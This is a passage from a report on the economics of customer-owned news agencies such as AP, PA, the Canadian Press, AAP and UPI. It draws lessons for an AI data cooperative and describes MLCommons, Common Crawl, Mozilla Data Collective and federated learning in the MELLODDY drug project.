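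In Le's model, readers in each town decide whether to buy a newspaper, and they value its agency's news more when the agency has more members. Newspapers earn money from readers and advertisers. A potential new newspaper decides whether to open and whether to take AP, UP, both or neither, based on the profits it expects later. Existing newspapers get occasional chances to add an agency. Under AP's exclusivity, a newspaper cannot choose AP if a member already publishes in the same city and field. Le chose the costs that made newspapers' decisions in the model match their real ones as closely as possible. Le then removed the exclusivity and solved the model again, adjusting newspapers' expectations of how the agencies would grow until they matched the growth in the model.

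Le estimates that in 1908, averaged over all possible places, subscribing to UP cost a newspaper $2.26 per resident of its town, compared with $0.50 for AP, in 1928 dollars. (A later passage of the study dates the same figures to 1912.) In a town of 10,000 people, that would be $22,600 a year for UP and $5,000 for AP. AP was cheaper because it had more members near any given town to share the wires. Readers in 1908 also valued AP's news at more than one and a half times UP's. Most newspapers would have joined AP if they had been free to choose.

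In the model, UP has 30% fewer members in 1920 and 40% fewer in 1924 without AP's exclusivity. Its lost revenue passes $1 million within four years, the most anyone inside UP thought the company was worth. Within eight years, the loss nears $8 million, the value of Scripps's entire newspaper estate. Le concludes that UP would probably have closed.

That conclusion depends on how long Scripps would have kept paying. Scripps was already subsidising UP in 1912 and said that UP should make it possible for anyone to found a newspaper in any American city, so losses that would have stopped a purely commercial owner might not have stopped Scripps. The model also somewhat overstates AP's growth. But other evidence supports the conclusion. The trial court found that AP's restrictions had helped other agencies to grow, and Silberstein-Loeb notes that the government's own lawyers accepted that UP and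 the International News Service had benefited.

AP could have hurt UP more by barring its members from buying news elsewhere. Its bylaws allowed this, but in 1915 the US Attorney General advised that AP could choose its members and could not stop them from using other agencies. AP did not enforce the clause, and by the early 1940s more than 300 of its members also subscribed to UP. Le estimates that enforcing it would have cut UP's membership by 15%.

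AP's exclusivity hurt readers, but less than it would have without UP. In Le's model, readers are about 4% better off if the exclusivity ends, even if UP closes, and about 12% worse off if the exclusivity stays and UP is not in the market.

### Why members kept a rule that held AP back

AP's exclusivity rule sent customers to its main competitor and limited its own membership, which Le estimates would have been about 8% larger without it. A company that wanted to maximise its agency's sales would have had good reason to drop the rule. But AP belonged to newspapers, which made their money from readers and advertisers in their own towns.

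In the model, ending exclusivity would not have raised the profits of existing members, even if UP had closed. Each would have belonged to a larger and cheaper network, but new local competitors with the same AP news would have cancelled the gain. Newspapers in large cities, where a newcomer was most likely, would have lost the most. Members would have done best with exclusivity and no UP, which would have raised their profits by about 10%, but they had no way to keep UP out.

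Members treated exclusivity as property. In 1911 the Boston Transcript listed its AP franchise at $1 million. Field offered $250,000 for the morning membership of Hearst's Herald-American in Chicago, and Hearst refused. Splitting an assessment with a new competitor saved little compared with these sums.

Few members had a direct interest in any one application, so the others could easily have outvoted them. According to Hand, they held back because each member knew that one of its own competitors might apply one day, and that it would then need the votes of the members it was now asked to overrule. The cost formula also gave distant members little reason to object to an applicant's exclusion. A second morning paper in Chicago would not have lowered the bill of a member in Texas, and most of the local news it sent in would have duplicated what AP already had.

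McCormick, the Tribune's publisher, used this mutual dependence openly. When other members asked him to waive the protest against the Sun, he offered to do so if they waived their own rights, and they dropped the subject. He also applied for an afternoon membership in Chicago, although the Tribune had no afternoon edition and no plans for one, which gave the city's afternoon members a reason to defend the protest rule too. His grandfather, Joseph Medill, had attacked the New York monopoly decades earlier.

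AP's board sometimes saw that excluding applicants hurt the organisation. On a few occasions it had to plead with members to admit applicants in places that mattered to AP, according to Silberstein-Loeb. But the board also turned away a one-cent newspaper in Newark because the paper undersold existing members. AP's main steps towards easier admission, in 1900, 1942 and 1943, each followed a court ruling, an investigation or a lawsuit.

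### What carries over to AI data

Silberstein-Loeb (2014) suggests in *Read All About It* that online publishers could learn from how news agencies used cooperation and contracts to protect the value of their reports, and that regulated cooperation need not be anticompetitive. AI developers could learn from this history too, but their market and product differ from those of newspapers.

AP's members mostly sold to different readers. A fire report from Seattle was useful to a New York paper, and the Seattle paper lost nothing by sending it. The six successful applicants fit this pattern, since each published in a different city from the member whose protest right covered it. AI developers sell similar products to customers all over the world, so in AP's terms they are all in the same city and field. If a data cooperative copied AP's protest right, almost any member could object to almost any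 applicant.

The New York papers that hired boats together are a closer parallel because they shared a city. They could share the cost of meeting a ship and still compete in how they reported its news. Developers could likewise share checked medical questions and still compete in how they train on them. The parallel also suggests a risk, because Medill's complaint was about how the New York group used its joint control.

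AP's rule on contributions would be easy to adapt. Developers come across some useful data while doing other work, such as errors in a public dataset or a test question with two correct answers. A cooperative could require members to report these finds, as AP required its members to share spontaneous news, and let them keep data they commission. Reporting an error takes little effort and reveals little about a developer's plans.

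AP's cost formula would be harder for AI developers to copy. AP charged each member by the size of its territory, so a newspaper that doubled its circulation paid no more. AI developers have no separate territories, so under AP's rule for members in the same city, a start-up would pay as much as the largest company. Charging by revenue would be fairer, but members would pay more as they succeeded, which AP avoided. AP also spread its costs over more than 1,200 newspapers, so losing one barely changed the others' bills. If one of five developers paying equal shares left a data cooperative, each of the other four would pay 25% more.

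News also loses its value much faster than datasets do. A news report loses most of its value within hours, once a competitor has printed it, so AP's ban on sharing news had to hold only until publication, and a leak spoiled one story. A set of worked mathematics problems can stay useful for years, so a ban on sharing it would have to last as long, and a single leak could give outsiders everything the members had paid for.

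The same difference makes expulsion a weaker punishment for AI developers. A newspaper that AP suspended immediately lost the next day's news, but a developer expelled from a data cooperative keeps the datasets it has downloaded and loses only future additions. Held-out tests are more like a news service, because an expelled developer gets no score for its next model.

Long-lasting data makes a stronger case for an entry charge. AP's newcomers gained little from past news, but a developer that joins a data cooperative late gets data that others have paid for. Suppose five members have each spent $10 million on data that is still useful. A sixth could pay $8.33 million, and the cooperative could refund $1.67 million to each of the five, so that all six had paid the same. If the data had lost half its value, the charge would be half as much. Unlike AP's charge, it would depend on what the newcomer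 received and not on whom it competed with.

A data cooperative that shut out competitors would probably drive them to other suppliers, as AP drove newspapers to UP. UP needed years of subsidy to match AP's network, whereas excluded developers could already buy from Mercor and its rivals. These alternatives would limit the harm to outsiders, but they would also leave members with less of an advantage to protect.

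## What became of news agencies owned by their customers?

The Supreme Court's 1945 ruling stopped Associated Press (AP) members from keeping out local competitors, and the agency grew. By 2010 about 1,500 dailies owned it, according to *As US papers struggle, AP net profit falls 65%* (2010), up from 1,179 in 1942. The country had fewer dailies by then, so nearly all of them belonged to AP.

AP also found customers who were not members. It began selling news to radio stations in 1941, started its own radio network in 1974 and set up an international video agency in 1994. Foreign newspapers and broadcasters could subscribe for a fee without joining. US newspapers supplied all of AP's income at the start but only about 30% by 2007, when broadcasters around the world supplied 37%.

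### The revolt of 2008

In 2008 many AP members gave the two years' notice required to leave, because their advertising income was falling and they disliked a new rate structure. *Down on the Wire* (Ricchiardi, 2009) reported that the Columbus Dispatch in Ohio expected to save more than $800,000 a year by leaving, and the Star Tribune in Minneapolis $1 million. The Tribune Company gave notice for all nine of its dailies. By April 2009 about 180 members, or roughly one in eight, had given notice in the previous two years.

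Some newspapers tried to replace AP with smaller versions of it. In Ohio, Florida and the Northeast, dailies in neighbouring cities that used to compete began to share stories on what Newsonomics, a site about the news business, called makeshift "wires". New York's newspapers had started AP in much the same way in the 1840s.

AP cut newspapers' assessments by $30 million for 2009 and another $35 million for 2010, according to MacMillan's *AP cuts newspaper rates, moves to protect web news*. If US newspapers still supplied about 30% of AP's 2008 revenue of $747.7 million, the two cuts together came to 29% of the roughly $224 million they were paying. AP also let members leave with one year's notice and gave a discount to those that kept a two-year notice period.

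Within months, about 50 newspapers withdrew their cancellation notices, according to Editor & Publisher's *50 Papers Rescind Associated Press Cancellation Notices*. Poynter (2010), a journalism institute, reported that by October 2010 the revolt was over and no newspaper "of any size" had left. AP's executives credited the lower rates, a choice of cheaper packages and their own visits to members. They had an interest in saying so, but the head of Heartland, a chain that returned, also cited the new rates and packages.

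The concessions were expensive. AP's revenue fell to $676.1 million in 2009, its first fall since 1993, and it made a profit only because it had sold its German-language service. But the notice period had given AP time to bargain while the members were still paying. A data cooperative could also require two years' notice, though several generations of AI models can appear in that time and developers might refuse to commit for so long.

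The Tribune papers left AP in 2013 and bought their international and business news from Reuters. They came back two years later, partly because Reuters could not match AP's sports coverage. Poynter (2014) reported that a full AP service cost a typical big-city paper over $1 million a year, and that a limited one cost about half as much as the full basic package.

### Chains that became their own agencies

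In March 2024 Gannett, the largest American newspaper chain, and McClatchy, another large chain, said they would stop using AP's journalism. Bauder (2024), in *Gannett, McClatchy news chains say they will stop using Associated Press content*, reported that the two chains had more than 230 outlets between them and would probably save millions of dollars. Bauder covers the media for AP and so was reporting on an employer, but Gannett was clearly in financial trouble, having lost $1.03 billion since 2018, its last profitable year.

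Gannett also had a substitute for AP that the Columbus Dispatch had lacked. It owned USA Today and more than 200 regional papers, which could share stories, and it signed a contract with Reuters for world news. A chain that large can do much of what AP's members once needed a cooperative to do. Rick Edmonds, a media business analyst at Poynter, thought the break with AP was more likely to last than earlier ones, because readers could now get national news free from many sources and the chains wanted to spend their money on local reporting.

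Both chains kept buying AP's election results. AP has counted American votes since 1848, and no federal body does the job. A chain can get general news elsewhere, but it cannot easily replace a count that needs people in every county.

Lee Enterprises, which publishes dozens of dailies, went further in 2026 and tried to end its AP contract eight months early. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Lee wanted more local and regional news, while AP was moving towards video and national topics. AP's general counsel replied that the contract gave AP full control over its content and guaranteed no particular amount or mix. If Lee stopped paying, AP could charge it 1% monthly interest. Newspapers like Lee's had once set AP's priorities, but Lee was now arguing with AP as any customer might with a supplier.

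AP did not move away from local coverage in reaction to Lee. Its executive editor, Julie Pace, said that AP had planned its cuts before learning of Lee's decision. AP offered buyouts to more than 120 American staff that April. The change may still reinforce itself, since a newspaper that gets less of the news it wants has less reason to pay for AP, and AP then has less reason to serve it.

### More income from outsiders than from owners

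AP's revenue was about $510 million in 2017, roughly a third less than in 2008. More recent revenue figures are percentages of the total. Content licensing brought in 82% of revenue in 2023, according to Tobitt's *Advertising, philanthropy and AI*, and the rest came from newsroom software, services to broadcasters and smaller lines of business. *AP by the numbers*, the agency's summary of 2024, reports customers in nearly 150 countries but doesn't give the number of members.

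By 2026 the big US newspaper companies supplied 10% of AP's revenue or slightly less. Technology companies supplied 15% to 20% in late 2025. AP's revenue chief, Kristin Heitmann, said in an interview with The Rebooting Show, *The AP's pivot to tech*, that she expected that share to double within a few years. The technology companies buy photographs, video and election data as well as material for AI models.

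Technology companies overtook newspapers as a source of AP's income within four years. Over that period, income from newspapers fell by 25% and income from technology companies grew by 200%, according to Bauder (2026), in *AP says it will offer buyouts*. Technology income therefore tripled, so four years earlier it equalled only 5% to 7% of AP's current income, while newspaper income equalled about 13%.

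Control has changed much less. Edmonds described AP in 2024 as a non-profit cooperative that its newspaper members controlled, with an 11-member board weighted towards current and former newspaper executives. Three directors had worked for Gannett, which was about to stop using AP's news. The customers who supplied most of AP's income had no comparable influence over the board. They are also less tied to AP than members were when they had to give two years' notice to leave, since AP's AI licences generally run for one to three years.

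Daisy Veerasingham is AP's first chief executive who did not come from American newspapers. She told McKinsey, in *How a 180-year-old news institution prepares for its next reinvention*, that AP had changed radically from the newspaper cooperative it used to be, and that its structure "could—or may have to—evolve". She did not name a new structure, and said that independent reporting mattered more than the legal form.

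### The AP Fund for Journalism

Donors now pay for some local newsrooms to get AP's service. In 2024 AP set up an affiliated charity, the AP Fund for Journalism, to raise at least $100 million for state and local news. Fundraising was ahead of plan by September 2025, according to Axios' *AP running ahead of plan on $100M fundraising goal, CEO says* (2025).

In October 2026 the AP Fund for Journalism announced it was giving 200 state and local newsrooms AP's election coverage and related resources until the end of the year. Editor & Publisher's *AP Fund for Journalism expands election resources to 200 local newsrooms nationwide* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, three foundations and several individual philanthropists as supporters. Google also pays AP for news as a customer.

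AP's old assessment formula divided its costs among the newspapers that used it. The fund replaces part of that money with donations, which help newsrooms that could not afford the price but last only while donors stay interested. A shared data body could also use donations to pay for access for start-ups or universities.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

Owners of Britain's provincial newspapers founded the Press Association in 1868 because they were dissatisfied with the news the private telegraph companies sold them. It supplied them with reports from London and the rest of the country, which few of them could have gathered alone. It was legally a company, but its shareholders were its customers and ran it for their common benefit.

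The Press Association's dependence on a shrinking number of newspaper groups caused trouble long before the internet. In the 1990s two regional groups, Northcliffe and Westminster Press, set up a competing agency called UK News, which did not last. The Press Association expanded into other businesses, including a photograph library and a weather forecasting business that it later sold. Now called PA Media, it has about two dozen shareholders and still belongs mainly to national and regional newspaper publishers.

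The Canadian Press began in 1917 as a way for Canadian newspapers to exchange news, and it was a non-profit cooperative for most of its history. Then the chains grew large enough to exchange news internally. CanWest, which owned many of the country's big-city dailies, left in 2007 and ran its own news service. Sun Media, another large chain, left around the end of the decade. The agency also had a shortfall in its pension fund, which the fewer remaining members would have had to cover.

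In 2010 Torstar and the owners of the Globe and Mail and Montreal's La Presse agreed to take over the Canadian Press as a for-profit company. Many of the papers that had been members became ordinary customers. Torstar, the Globe and Mail and La Presse's former parent still own the agency, which employs about 180 people.

Newspaper publishers founded the Australian Associated Press (AAP) in 1935. By 2020 News Corp Australia and Nine owned most of it. They were helping to support a service that also sold news to their smaller competitors. In March 2020 the owners announced that AAP would close within months, saying it could not compete with free news online.

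A group of investors and philanthropists bought the news service instead and relaunched it that August as a non-profit, with about half its former journalists. News Corp had already set up its own wire. AAP has since depended on government grants and donations as well as subscriptions.

### United Press International, an agency its customers did not own

United Press, which had sold news to the papers that AP turned away, outlived the 1945 ruling by decades. In 1958 it merged with Hearst's International News Service to become United Press International (UPI), which the Scripps company owned nearly all of. UPI offered much the same service as AP to many of the same papers. As afternoon papers closed and more cities had only one daily, editors who could afford only one agency usually kept AP.

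UPI lost money in most years from the early 1960s. In 1979 Scripps offered newspapers and broadcasters partnership shares in the agency, which would have made some of its customers part-owners, but too few wanted them. In 1982 Scripps sold UPI for one dollar. UPI went through bankruptcy in 1985 and 1991, changed owners several times, and in 1999 sold its contracts with broadcasters to AP. Since 2000 it has belonged to a media company of the Unification Church, and it now publishes on a far smaller scale.

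UPI's losses fell on one owner, who could stop paying. AP could spread a shortfall over more than a thousand members, each of which would have lost its own news supply if AP had closed. When AP's members objected to their bills in 2008, they threatened to leave and then negotiated, whereas newspapers unhappy with UPI could cancel.

| Agency | Early owners | Main strains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
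| Associated Press | US daily newspapers | Shrinking newspapers; large chains leaving | Still a cooperative, with 10% or less of its income from big US newspaper companies |
| Press Association | British provincial newspapers | A competing agency; fewer and larger newspaper groups | Newspaper publishers still own most of it; it has added other businesses |
| Canadian Press | Canadian newspapers | Two large chains leaving; pension shortfall | A for-profit company with three owners since 2010 |
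| Australian Associated Press | Australian newspapers | Two dominant owners; free news online | A non-profit since 2020 |
| United Press International | Scripps | Competition from AP; years of losses | Two bankruptcies; much smaller |

### What the cases support

Large members did the most damage where there were few others to share the cost. The Canadian Press stopped being a cooperative within a few years of two chains leaving, and two owners were enough to close AAP. AP lost its two biggest newspaper customers in 2024 with much less harm, because thousands of other customers were paying. A cooperative of the leading AI developers would resemble AAP more than AP because it would have few owners.

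The chains that left these agencies had usually built a substitute first, or could build one quickly. Gannett, CanWest and News Corp each had enough newspapers to supply their own news wire. AI developers can make or buy their own data from the start, which suggests that a data cooperative should concentrate on work that even a large member cannot do alone. AP's vote count is a good model, since chains that dropped AP's news kept paying for the count. A secret test whose results competitors trust might keep members in the same way, because a developer cannot credibly set one for itself.

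The decline of newspapers weakened AP, the Canadian Press and AAP at the same time, because their members were all losing the same kind of advertising. AI developers' revenue is growing fast, but they draw on the same investors and sell to the same kinds of customer, so they could all have a bad year together and might all ask for lower assessments.

Outside sales kept AP in business, but they also left newspapers controlling an organisation that mostly serves other customers. A data cooperative that sold to hospitals, universities and smaller developers could reach the same point within years rather than a century. It would help to settle in the founding rules whether a customer that pays enough can become a member.

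The Canadian Press and AAP both kept their news services running after converting to a new legal form, although AAP shrank. The agencies still served the public, but their members no longer controlled them jointly. Whether the conversions succeeded depends on whether the cooperatives existed for their members or for everyone who relied on their work.

Five agencies in four countries are too few to show how often any of this happens. They all sold news to newspapers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the trouble came from cooperative ownership and how much from the decline of print. UPI had similar customers but an ordinary commercial owner, and it did worse than AP, which is some evidence against blaming the cooperative form. But UPI collapsed before the internet, and AP was a large part of the cause. Agencies that remain customer-owned also attract less attention than those that break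 up. Germany's dpa, for example, still belongs to well over a hundred media companies.

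## Which bodies already share data among AI developers?

Many AI developers already use the same sources of data, though they have no joint organization comparable to a news agency. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies, publishes speech recordings, photographs and tests for AI systems. Common Crawl, an American charity, provides free copies of billions of web pages. Mozilla Data Collective lets communities offer texts and recordings on their own terms. Several drug companies, which build AI models for their own research, have trained models together without showing one another their data.

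### MLCommons and its dues

MLCommons began with MLPerf, a set of tests that time how fast computers train and run AI models. Chip and server makers wanted speed measurements that customers would believe, since customers had little reason to trust a company's tests of its own machines. In 2020 the companies behind MLPerf formed MLCommons to run the tests. ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* lists it as a business league, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. It has more than 125 members, according to MLCommons' *Our Members*.

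Dues depend mainly on the number of employees. MLCommons' *Get Involved* gives these rates for the main classes:

| Class | Who belongs to it | Yearly dues | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, large | Companies with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | Yes |
| General, small | Companies with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | Yes |
| General, academic | Faculty of non-profit universities | None | Yes |
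| Automotive sponsor | Organisations interested only in tests for cars | $18,000 | Limited |
| Observer, large | Non-profits and public bodies with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | No |
| Observer, small | Non-profits and public bodies with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | No |
| Observer, very small or individual | Organisations with fewer than 10 employees, and individuals | None | No |

MLCommons members that pay dues also pay a joining fee equal to one year's dues. Dues for large companies were $75,000 in 2024, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*, and have since risen by a fifth.

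Voting rights depend on the type of member, not on what it pays. A government agency that pays $90,000 has no vote, while a professor who pays nothing can vote. Under AP's old bylaws, by contrast, members got extra votes by buying bonds. Dues rise with company size, but a company with 100,000 employees pays only five times as much as one with ten.

MLCommons's voting members elect a board of nine unpaid directors, who give the association one to three and a half hours a week. It has no employees, and a management company runs most of its meetings, membership and finances. In 2024 MLCommons paid outside engineers and other consultants $6.2 million, about three-quarters of its spending. These figures come from its tax return, which Siviq has republished online.

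The association's revenue rose from $1.4 million in 2020 to $7.8 million in 2024. Dues supplied $3.1 million of the 2024 total, less than half of the association's costs, and sponsors supplied $4.4 million. At the 2024 rate, 42 large companies could have supplied all the dues, so most members pay the lower rate or nothing. Spending nearly tripled in 2024, and the association made a small loss. A data cooperative that relied on assessments alone could not have grown so quickly, but sponsors can withdraw more easily than members who have given notice.

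### Open projects, closed projects and export controls

MLCommons members work in groups that have different access rules. Anyone may join the groups that make datasets, write medical tests or study AI risk. Only members and affiliates may join the groups for the main speed tests. Affiliates are registered outsiders who may watch but not submit results. The datasets are free to everyone, so large companies pay mainly for a say in how MLCommons measures their products and for the right to publish their scores.

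The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps lists of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive certain American technology. These organisations may also join MLCommons, but they may take part only in its open projects. An older version of MLCommons' *Get Involved*, from about 2022, counted the datasets group as closed, along with the private review of test results and board seats. MLCommons has since opened the datasets group, so a company on one of the lists can now help build its speech data.

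American export restrictions would directly affect a cooperative of AI developers, because the Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Chinese maker of language models, to its Entity List in January 2025. The rules generally exempt publicly available information, so an open dataset is much easier to share across borders than one restricted to members. A cooperative that kept its best data for members would have to check which of them could lawfully receive it.

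Whether the restriction drives members away is unclear. MLCommons reports membership changes to the American competition authorities, and one of the resulting Federal Register notices lists nine members that had withdrawn. They include the Chinese server makers Inspur and xFusion, and Inspur was added to the Commerce Department's main list in 2023. But five of the nine were from outside China, and the notice doesn't include reasons for the withdrawals.

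### What MLCommons has released

MLCommons offers five datasets. Two are large collections of speech, and the others contain single spoken words in many languages, photographs from homes around the world, and driving scenes. The largest speech collection, Unsupervised People's Speech, holds more than a million hours of audio. The datasets group took the recordings from the Internet Archive, a digital library, and used only those that are out of copyright or licensed for reuse.

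The group used software to analyse the recordings. According to MLCommons' *Introducing the Unsupervised People’s Speech dataset*, one program found about 821,000 hours of speech, and OpenAI's speech model Whisper recognised 89 languages. But Whisper's third most common result was a label meaning that it had found no speech and could not identify a language. The group was still looking for duplicates when it released the data. The recordings have a known origin and clear rights, but nobody accountable has checked most of their content, so they fall short of verified data.

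In *Building Data Infrastructure for Low-Resource Languages*, Luger, Mosquera-Gómez and colleagues (2025) explain why MLCommons does this work. Most public datasets, they write, are small, never updated, or licensed only for research, and companies need data they may use in products. They argue that a modest investment can bring a large return, citing ImageNet, a 2009 collection of labelled pictures that cost less than half a million dollars and helped start modern machine learning. They also acknowledge that some people in the recordings may not know they are in a dataset and may not want to be, and that the group has not yet found an efficient way to remove voices.

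MLCommons and Common Crawl are also working together on low-resource languages. Common Crawl labels its web pages by language, but its program recognises only 80. The datasets group therefore asked volunteers to mark the language of each part of sample texts in more than 400 languages. Their answers are meant to form a held-out set for scoring language-recognition programs, which anyone will be able to submit. The group expects Common Crawl to adopt the best programs if they are fast enough.

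By February 2025 the volunteers had made just over 600 annotations, or about one and a half per language. Volunteering had produced a good plan and good software, but little skilled labour. Creating training data for these languages probably requires paid workers, as gathering news from small towns did.

MLCommons keeps some of the prompts in AILuminate, its safety test, secret from developers. Its members share measurements more readily than training data, probably because a joint measurement helps every member that sells a good machine.

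### Common Crawl and its donors

The entrepreneur Gilad Elbaz founded the Common Crawl Foundation, a charity under American tax law, in 2007. Its program CCBot saves copies of web pages, adding three to five billion a month to an archive of more than 300 billion, according to Common Crawl. *Common Crawl Foundation*, an entry in the directory of IIPC, an association of web archives, puts the archive's size at over nine petabytes (nine million gigabytes). Amazon's cloud business includes the archive in its sponsored open data program.

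Anyone may download Common Crawl's archive without paying, joining or asking permission. beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work* quotes an Atlantic article reporting that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have all used the archive to train language models. Common Crawl does not check whether pages are true, and it cuts off long files. The limit was one mebibyte (about a million characters of plain English) until March 2025 and has been five since. Each developer does its own filtering. Developers therefore share the cost of collecting the data and compete on what they do with it, much as New York's newspapers once shared the boats that met arriving ships.

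Common Crawl, whose archive many of the best-known AI models depended on, received less than $300,000 a year on average from 2007 to 2022. Card's *Financing Common Crawl* used tax filings to add up everything the charity received in that period. Elbaz gave about $4 million through a family foundation, Microsoft gave $155,000 in two payments, and nobody else gave anything.

AI developers began donating to Common Crawl in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. For comparison, Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its posts. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation* reports that the charity had revenue of $1.5 million in 2024, including $500,000 from the Elbaz foundation and $100,000 from Stanford University.

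Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that no donor has any control over what the charity collects, publishes or removes, and that gifts from companies cover only a small fraction of its needs. But the 2023 gifts together equalled a third of the next year's revenue and matched what the Elbaz foundation gave that year. Skrenta told The Atlantic that the archive costs millions of dollars to run, which is more than the charity takes in. Amazon's sponsorship probably covers part of the difference, and if so, Common Crawl depends on another AI company in a way that its revenue figures do not reflect.

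Neither the developers who use Common Crawl's data nor the publishers whose pages it collects have a vote in how it is run. Granted AI, a database of grant-makers, lists three unpaid officers and directors, with Gil Elbaz as president. A developer that wants more pages in Hindi or fewer duplicates can ask, donate, or do the work itself.

### The dispute with publishers

In November 2025 The Atlantic accused the charity Common Crawl of supplying AI companies with paywalled articles and misleading the publishers who had asked it to delete them. The Atlantic's reporter, Alex Reisner, looked up publishers' websites in Common Crawl's public search tool. For more than 1,000 domains, including those of the BBC, Reuters and the Washington Post, the tool wrongly showed that some crawls had captured nothing. At least one publisher had concluded from the tool that its articles were gone.

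Skrenta called the accusations false and wrote that CCBot does not log in to websites, does not evade restrictions and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. Even if this is true, the archive could still contain paywalled articles, because some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and then run code in the browser that hides the text from non-subscribers. A crawler that never runs the code saves the full text.

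Skrenta's account of deletion also explains much of the confusion. Common Crawl stores pages in files that it cannot edit later without damaging them. When a publisher asks for removal, the charity leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools. A publisher that searches the archive then finds nothing, but a developer that downloads the old files still gets the articles. Skrenta regards this as standard practice among web archives and denies that it conceals anything. The publishers had asked for deletion, though, and could not tell from the search tool that their articles were still in the old files.

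The dispute has since become a legal one. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American publishers, had sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it stop copying the publishers' protected content and delete what it had. Common Crawl publishes a register of owners who have asked it not to crawl their sites, including the Guardian, the Financial Times, News Corp, Reuters and AP. A single entry from another trade association covers more than 900 news sites.

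AP's request is understandable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all pay for its news, and a free archive of the same articles would weaken its position in the next negotiation. But the requests also lower the quality of the archive for everyone else. Edited news is among the more reliable text on the web, and as its owners withdraw, a larger share of the remaining pages will be of unknown quality.

A shared data body should therefore store each supplier's material so that it can delete one item without rebuilding the rest, and it should let suppliers confirm the deletion themselves. Publishers also had no representation in Common Crawl's governance and no quick way to settle a complaint, so they went to their lawyers.

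### Mozilla Data Collective and its contributors' terms

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has tried to get consent first. Since 2017 its Common Voice project has collected recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and more than half a million people have taken part. When generative AI made such data more valuable, some of the contributing communities began to ask who was profiting. Some still wanted to give their recordings to everyone, while others wanted control or money.

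Mozilla Data Collective opened in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026). It hosts hundreds of datasets in more than 300 languages, including literature in Hazaragi from Afghanistan, oral histories in the Mada language of Cameroon and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland. Contributors can share their data openly, ask for credit, restrict it to education or research, limit it to certain countries, or charge for it. They can also approve or refuse each request for access.

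The organisation reviews every contributor and dataset before admitting them. It rejects copyrighted material if the uploader does not hold the rights, and it does not treat a claim of fair use alone as enough. Common Crawl, by contrast, leaves such questions to users of its archive. The organisation's review makes a dataset's origin and rights clear, but it doesn't guarantee accurate transcripts or good translations.

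The platform plans to let contributors set a price and keep all of it, with developers paying the platform a separate fee on top. The founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, hopes that open prices will help communities bargain together instead of selling through brokers. As of June 2026, the system for setting prices and licence terms was not yet available, so it is too early to say whether developers will pay.

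Lewis-Jong calls the organisation a "mission-locked" British social enterprise, a business whose founding rules commit it to a social purpose. The Mozilla Foundation has committed $10 million to start it. Lewis-Jong argues that ordinary charities struggle to build large systems and that investors in start-ups would push for quick growth. The founding rules protect the organisation's purpose but do not themselves give contributors a vote. Contributors decide what happens to their own datasets, while the organisation sets the platform's fees and admission rules.

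Mozilla's $10 million fits the earlier prediction that somebody other than the developers would have to pay for most data in small languages. The platform can bring such data to developers who would not otherwise have found it. Lewis-Jong describes it as a bridge between developers and communities that data markets have overlooked, and it does not try to replace the large data suppliers.

When every contributor chooses the terms, a company that wants speech in 50 languages might have to follow 50 sets of conditions. One might forbid commercial use while another forbids use in a particular country. Contributors who allow downloads have only the licence to control what happens to the copies.

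### Federated learning, step by step

Drug companies hold data that they would not put on such a platform on any terms. A company that publishes its laboratory results shows its rivals which diseases it is working on and which molecules look promising. But all the large companies want a model that predicts from a molecule's structure how it will behave in a test, so that chemists can skip molecules that are likely to fail. Such a model gets better when it is trained on more results.

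Federated learning lets several parties train a model in rounds on all their data while each keeps its data on its own systems. Garrido-Merchán includes consortia that use it among the ways to govern AI as a commons.

1. A coordinator sends every company the same starting model, whose predictions depend on millions of adjustable numbers.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own data, on its own computers. This changes the numbers.
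3. Each company sends the changes back to the coordinator and keeps the data.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to companies with more data, and applies the average to the model.
5. The coordinator sends out the improved model, and the companies repeat the process until it stops getting better.

If company *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* training examples and its training changes one of the model's numbers by *d*ₖ, the shared model's number changes by the sum of (*n*ₖ/*N*) × *d*ₖ over all companies. Suppose three companies have equal amounts of data, and training raises one number by 0.3 at company A, lowers it by 0.1 at B and raises it by 0.4 at C. The average change is (0.3 − 0.1 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.2, so each company's next copy of the model starts with that number 0.2 higher, although no company has seen another's molecules.

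Someone who studies the changes may be able to work out what kind of data produced them. Companies can hide the changes with secure aggregation, in which each pair of companies agrees on a random number that one adds to its change and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 7, A and C on −2, and B and C on 5. A adds 7 − 2 = 5, B adds −7 + 5 = −2, and C adds 2 − 5 = −3. The coordinator receives 5.3, −2.1 and −2.6, which are meaningless separately. Their sum is still 0.6 because the random numbers cancel out, and their average is still 0.2.

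### What ten drug companies gained

The largest published trial of this idea was MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022. Ten drug companies took part, among them AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK, Novartis and Janssen, the drug arm of Johnson & Johnson, along with seven other partners, including technology companies and universities. The European Union's programme for joint medical research paid €8 million of the roughly €18 million cost, and the drug companies contributed the rest in staff time and other resources. The partners worked under a fixed-term contract and did not form a permanent organisation.

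MELLODDY also protected the companies' data by splitting the model in two. The companies trained one part, the trunk, together. It turned the description of a molecule into features that are useful for many predictions. Each company kept a private part, the head, which used those features to predict the results of its own laboratory tests. The companies shared only changes to the trunk, so nobody learned what the others were testing for. They also scrambled the descriptions of their molecules with a key that the platform's operator did not have.

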